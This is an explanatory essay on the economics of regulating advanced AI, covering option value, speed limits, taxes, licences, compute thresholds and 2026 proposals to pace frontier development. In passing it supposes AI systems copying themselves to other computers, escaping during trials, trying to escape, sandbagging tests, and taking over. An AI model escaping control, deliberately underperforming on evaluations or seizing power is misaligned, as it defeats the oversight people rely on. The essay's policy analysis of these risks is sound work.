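In July 2026, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab released a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". The signatories warned that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They listed large-scale job losses among the risks and higher living standards among the opportunities. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". More than 200 people signed on the first day, including 16 Nobel laureates (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026), and the total was approaching 2,000 later that week (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*).

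The statement doesn't mention extinction, so signing it doesn't show that someone fears extinction. The signers include both Tyler Cowen, who has long doubted predictions of doom, and Yoshua Bengio, who fears a catastrophe.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, mocked the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed the call to steer AI and defended it. He thinks the industry's pursuit of human-level AI is in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

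Cochrane explained his objection further on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. He said economists who want a regulation should first identify a market failure, then show that the regulation could fix it, and then consider how the regulation itself might fail. He complained that the signatories had not taken the first step. That is a fair criticism of their four-sentence statement, but the market failures are easy to identify for catastrophic risk. Most of the harm would be an externality, and AI companies are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages they would owe.

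He would rather wait for problems to appear and then fix them. He pointed out that no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps, even though early aeroplanes were dangerous. Waiting is a reasonable approach to job losses, which governments can measure and respond to as they happen. It worked for aeroplanes because engineers could study each crash and build a better plane, but nobody could do that after extinction.

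### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can mistakenly block a safe technology or permit a dangerous one. The public is more likely to notice the second mistake, because the victims of a harmful drug can be identified, while nobody knows which patients a blocked drug would have saved. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious about ordinary products.

Suppose a new AI system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it brings benefits worth 100, and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it does harm worth 500. Releasing it now is worth

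0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose that a year's delay would cost a tenth of the benefits and reveal whether the system is safe. The regulator could then release it only if it was safe, which is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. The extra 41 is option value, which is what people gain by delaying an irreversible decision until they know more.

If the regulator learns nothing during the year, it faces the same gamble with smaller benefits. The gamble is then worth 31, which is 9 less than acting immediately. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of learning the truth during the year is more than 18 percent.

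Lost benefits can be irreversible too. If regulation delays a cure that AI would have found, patients will die who could have been saved. Laws can also be hard to repeal, so waiting before passing one has some option value. Cochrane says that Europe lost a generation of benefits by shutting out genetically modified food, and that vague fears often serve to protect established businesses.

Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which isn't always the cautious one. A government that slows AI unnecessarily can change its mind after losing some years, but extinction is irreversible. This is a good reason to act early against extinction in particular, provided that its probability is more than negligible and the law would reduce it.

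### Does waiting teach anything?

Economists who model the adoption of AI reach different answers partly because they make different assumptions about how people learn about its risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Todd Lensman conclude that society should adopt a new technology gradually if it learns about the risks over time, according to Gan's summary in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). This result depends on the assumption that people learn by waiting.

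Joshua Gans (2025) instead considered harms that people discover by using the technology. He argued that learning through use generally favours faster adoption. If people can learn about a danger in no other way, a long delay only postpones the discovery.

The value of a small trial depends on whether limiting the release also limits the harm. In the example above, suppose that waiting teaches nothing, but releasing the system to 5 percent of its eventual users for a year reveals whether it is safe. If a dangerous system does only 5 percent of its full harm during the trial, the trial is worth about 79, nearly as much as learning the truth for free. But if a dangerous system would escape and do all of its harm even in a trial, the trial is worth only about 31, less than the 40 from releasing the system to everyone at once.

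Evidence from ordinary products is a poor guide to the risk of losing control of an AI system. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms people roughly in proportion to how many use it, so a limited release teaches a lot while harming few people. But a system that can copy itself to other computers could do all of its harm from one laboratory. For that danger, learning by doing is safe only while the systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

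The value of waiting can also change as the technology improves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that the pause some people demanded in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are a "gold mine" for such research, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, people had to build more capable models before they could learn much by waiting. His company sold models throughout the period when he thought a pause was pointless, but his argument depends on whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones, not on his motives.

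### A speed limit

Companies usually know more about their models than regulators do. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works well regardless of what the company knows or how it learns.

In one model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good, so more of it is better, or bad, so more of it is worse. The company and the regulator can both learn which it is from scaling up and from the passage of time, though the company may learn more than the regulator.

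The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows, and sets that as a limit. As evidence comes in, it raises the limit faster or more slowly. Below the limit, the company can do what it likes and pays nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case.

If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than set the speed directly. A company that knows more might choose to go slower than the limit. The model assumes that the company is more willing to gamble than society is, perhaps because other people would suffer much of the harm. So if even the company sees reason to slow down, society benefits from letting it. The proof has to show that this still holds when everyone can learn more later.

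Under some technical conditions, the speed limit is also the only such rule that the regulator would never want to abandon later. This matters because a company may ignore rules it expects the regulator to abandon.

The guarantee holds only if the company is inclined to move too fast. A company that would take most of the blame for an accident while its rivals copied its successes might move too slowly, and a speed limit can't make it go faster. The regulator also needs its own estimate of the danger to set the limit. Although the rule doesn't require the regulator to know what the company knows, it can still fail if the regulator is wrong about the technology.

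Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, with hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and scaling up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A good outcome also doesn't prove taking the risk was wise, since most people who drive without a seat belt get home safely.

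### Comparing the instruments

A speed limit is only one of the ways a government could act. The main alternatives need different information and have different costs.

| Instrument | What the regulator must know | Main cost | Effect on incumbents | If other countries abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Who caused the harm and how large it was | Comes too late for the worst harm | Large firms can more easily pay or insure | Firms can move abroad |
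| Licences | Which developers are careful enough | Delay, and the power to play favourites | Strong protection from newcomers | Foreign models escape the rules |
| Testing before release | Which tests reveal the danger | Delay, and false reassurance | Some protection, since tests are a fixed cost | Untested foreign models still spread |
| Taxes | The expected harm from each model | Higher prices, even for safe models | Little, if the tax rises with a firm's computing | Work moves to untaxed countries |
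| Compute limits | Who uses how much computing power, and for what | Harmless large models suffer, dangerous small ones escape | Helps firms that already have strong models | Foreign rivals catch up |
| Pauses | That nobody is training stronger models | Everyone waits longer for the benefits | Keeps the current leaders in front | Foreign rivals catch up fastest |

Liability requires the least foresight, because a court can wait until the harm has happened. It therefore works badly when a company can't pay or nobody survives to sue.

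A tax avoids that problem by collecting the money beforehand, but the government has to estimate the expected harm to set the rate. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, the right tax is $10 billion. If the chance is 1 in a million, it is $100 million. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by at least that factor of 100. Gan also cites Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), who found that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about the risk. Charles Jones has raised the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which could be useful even if the rate were somewhat wrong.

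Licences and compulsory tests let a regulator stop a model before it does harm. Cochrane's strongest objection is that chatbots are a means of communication, and governments tend to censor means of communication that need their approval. He expects an official's first question to a new model to be who won the 2020 election. A law could limit the tests to weapons, hacking and evasion of control, but someone would still have to keep officials within those limits.

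Some people who are much more worried about AI share part of this fear. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse because it is the same for everyone.

A compute threshold measures danger poorly, though it is much more useful for deciding which developers to inspect. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that better algorithms may let developers build dangerous systems with less computing power, while many larger models are harmless. The forum is an industry body whose members would benefit from loose limits, but its point is correct. It recommends using compute thresholds at most as a first filter. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role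 of compute thresholds for AI governance* is more enthusiastic about thresholds but would use them similarly, to pick out the models that deserve closer scrutiny.

Testing before release doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. It also relies on models behaving normally in tests. The AI Futures Project worries that companies might train their models to underperform, though it thinks inspectors with access to the companies' systems could catch this.

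### Did regulation destroy nuclear power?

Cochrane's main historical warning is about nuclear power. "The ones who 'steered' nuclear power destroyed it," he wrote. On the podcast he blamed vague fears for shutting it off for a generation, which he says left the world with expensive electricity and a climate problem.

If that is right, it is a serious example of blocking a useful technology. Air pollution from coal plants used instead of reactors has killed many people, and those deaths attract much less attention than a reactor accident.

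But governments also made nuclear power possible. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act limited what private operators would have to pay after an accident. France gets most of its electricity from reactors built under a state-led programme, so government direction does not always destroy an industry. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had a dangerous fault that some Soviet engineers already knew about. An independent regulator with the power to shut it down might have saved lives and perhaps protected some of the industry's reputation.

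Nuclear power therefore illustrates both mistakes. It is also an easier case than the worst AI scenarios, because engineers in other countries could study Chernobyl and change their own reactors. Overly strict nuclear regulators gave up cheap electricity to prevent accidents that most of the world would survive. The same strictness could be easier to justify if it prevents extinction, provided extinction is likely enough.

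### What the law requires now

Neither the European Union nor the United States generally requires developers to get a licence before they release an advanced model. The EU comes closer to a general system of regulation. Under its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

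California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. At the earlier estimate of $14 million for 10²⁵ operations, training a model at that threshold would cost about $140 million. The law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't make them wait for approval. The legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

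The federal government mostly relies on companies' promises. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised board oversight, controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The "super intelligence" in the accord's title is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The government can also intervene without a new AI law, as it did when it suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

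Under these rules, companies still make most of the judgments about how dangerous their own models are. The information the rules produce is valuable if governments plan to wait and watch, but the rules don't slow any company down.

Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics may be too slow for this technology. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If a law takes two years to pass, a government that starts work on the law only once a dangerous capability exists will act two years late.

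Governments could shorten that gap by agreeing on the response before the evidence arrives. The Institute for Progress, a research organisation that stresses the benefits of faster science, proposes setting thresholds for the risks of AI that does AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources into safer research or into spreading existing AI more widely. Until then, no company would have to slow down. This preserves the option to act and imposes little burden beforehand, but someone still has to set the thresholds in the right place and measure the risks honestly.

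### Proposals to pace the frontier

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on tools for "pacing" AI, which means controlling how soon it reaches dangerous levels of ability. The AI Futures Project responded with four options:

- a temporary pause, in which companies use all of their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research
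- a ban on using any model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended
- a limit on existential risk, such as 1 percent per company per month, which outside assessors would enforce

The options differ in how much they demand of the regulator. A pause is fairly simple to check. Minimum shares for safety research are harder to check, because safety research and research on more capable AI often look alike. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results of their safety work and most of the code. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would then be paying for research that benefits its rivals.

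The risk limit restricts the danger directly, so a company can move quickly if it shows that this is safe. But the assessors would need to estimate something that nobody has measured. The suggested limit is also less strict than it sounds. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. The AI Futures Project calls this "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It still prefers the limit to racing at full speed, which carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover in its illustrative example.

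Cochrane objects that America can slow its own AI but not China's. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models. If so, the United States could delay for about a year on its own before China caught up. A longer delay would require an international agreement. A slowdown would also give American companies time to improve their security, so that rivals couldn't simply steal the next model. The project's estimates are only judgements, and if the lead is really two months, the United States could delay on its own for much less time.

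Amodei's plan has three parts: independent evaluators who work inside the companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he added an outline for a law, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

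According to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, while Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably short. He supposes that once AI can improve itself, it might take six more generations of models to reach a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei says researchers need. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because companies could keep using older models for research during each wait.

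Unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, a fixed waiting period doesn't change with the evidence. It would impose the same delay on a model that tests had shown to be safe as on one that had tried to escape. Regulators would need the power to lengthen or shorten it.

Who sets the pace of AI development matters as well as the pace itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and shouldn't be trusted to police it. A slowdown could help a leading company keep its position. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much. The rise is consistent with Karpf's suspicion, but one morning's trading is weak evidence.

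### Can a rule limit both danger and delay?

A government that fears both AI and China might promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that the government may be unable to keep both promises, because nobody knows how well safety research works.

Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month race to AI that surpasses the top human experts. The ceiling on risk is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Gan assumes that each halving would take 2.9 months if companies put all their computing power into safety. The work would then take at least 17.2 months, and the companies would have 30 months, the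 original 18 plus a year's delay.

If safety research is less productive than assumed, the work takes longer. If its productivity is below 57 percent (17.2/30) of the assumed level, no rule can keep both danger and delay within the promised limits, so the government must accept more of one or the other.

Even above that level, companies also need time to develop the models. Gan describes a plan in which they spend the first year entirely on safety. Their supply of chips keeps growing, so they can then do the same 18 months of development with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent. But customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would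 otherwise have received over five years.

The plan assumes that lessons from early models keep protecting people from later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as AI improves, the plan works only if safety research is more productive than Gan initially assumes.

Slowing down can even increase the danger. In Gan's model, each month that a dangerous AI system is in use adds some risk, and so does each advance to a stronger system. A slower company makes the same advances but spends more months with dangerous systems. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting companies' research through minimum shares of computing power would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The case for slowing AI therefore depends on what people do with the time, as Amodei says.

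Companies could also do more safety work without slowing down, by taking the computing power from customers. In Gan's companion paper on allocation, doing this early in the 18 months cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. These figures also rest on the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers, but this policy would give foreign rivals no extra time to catch up.
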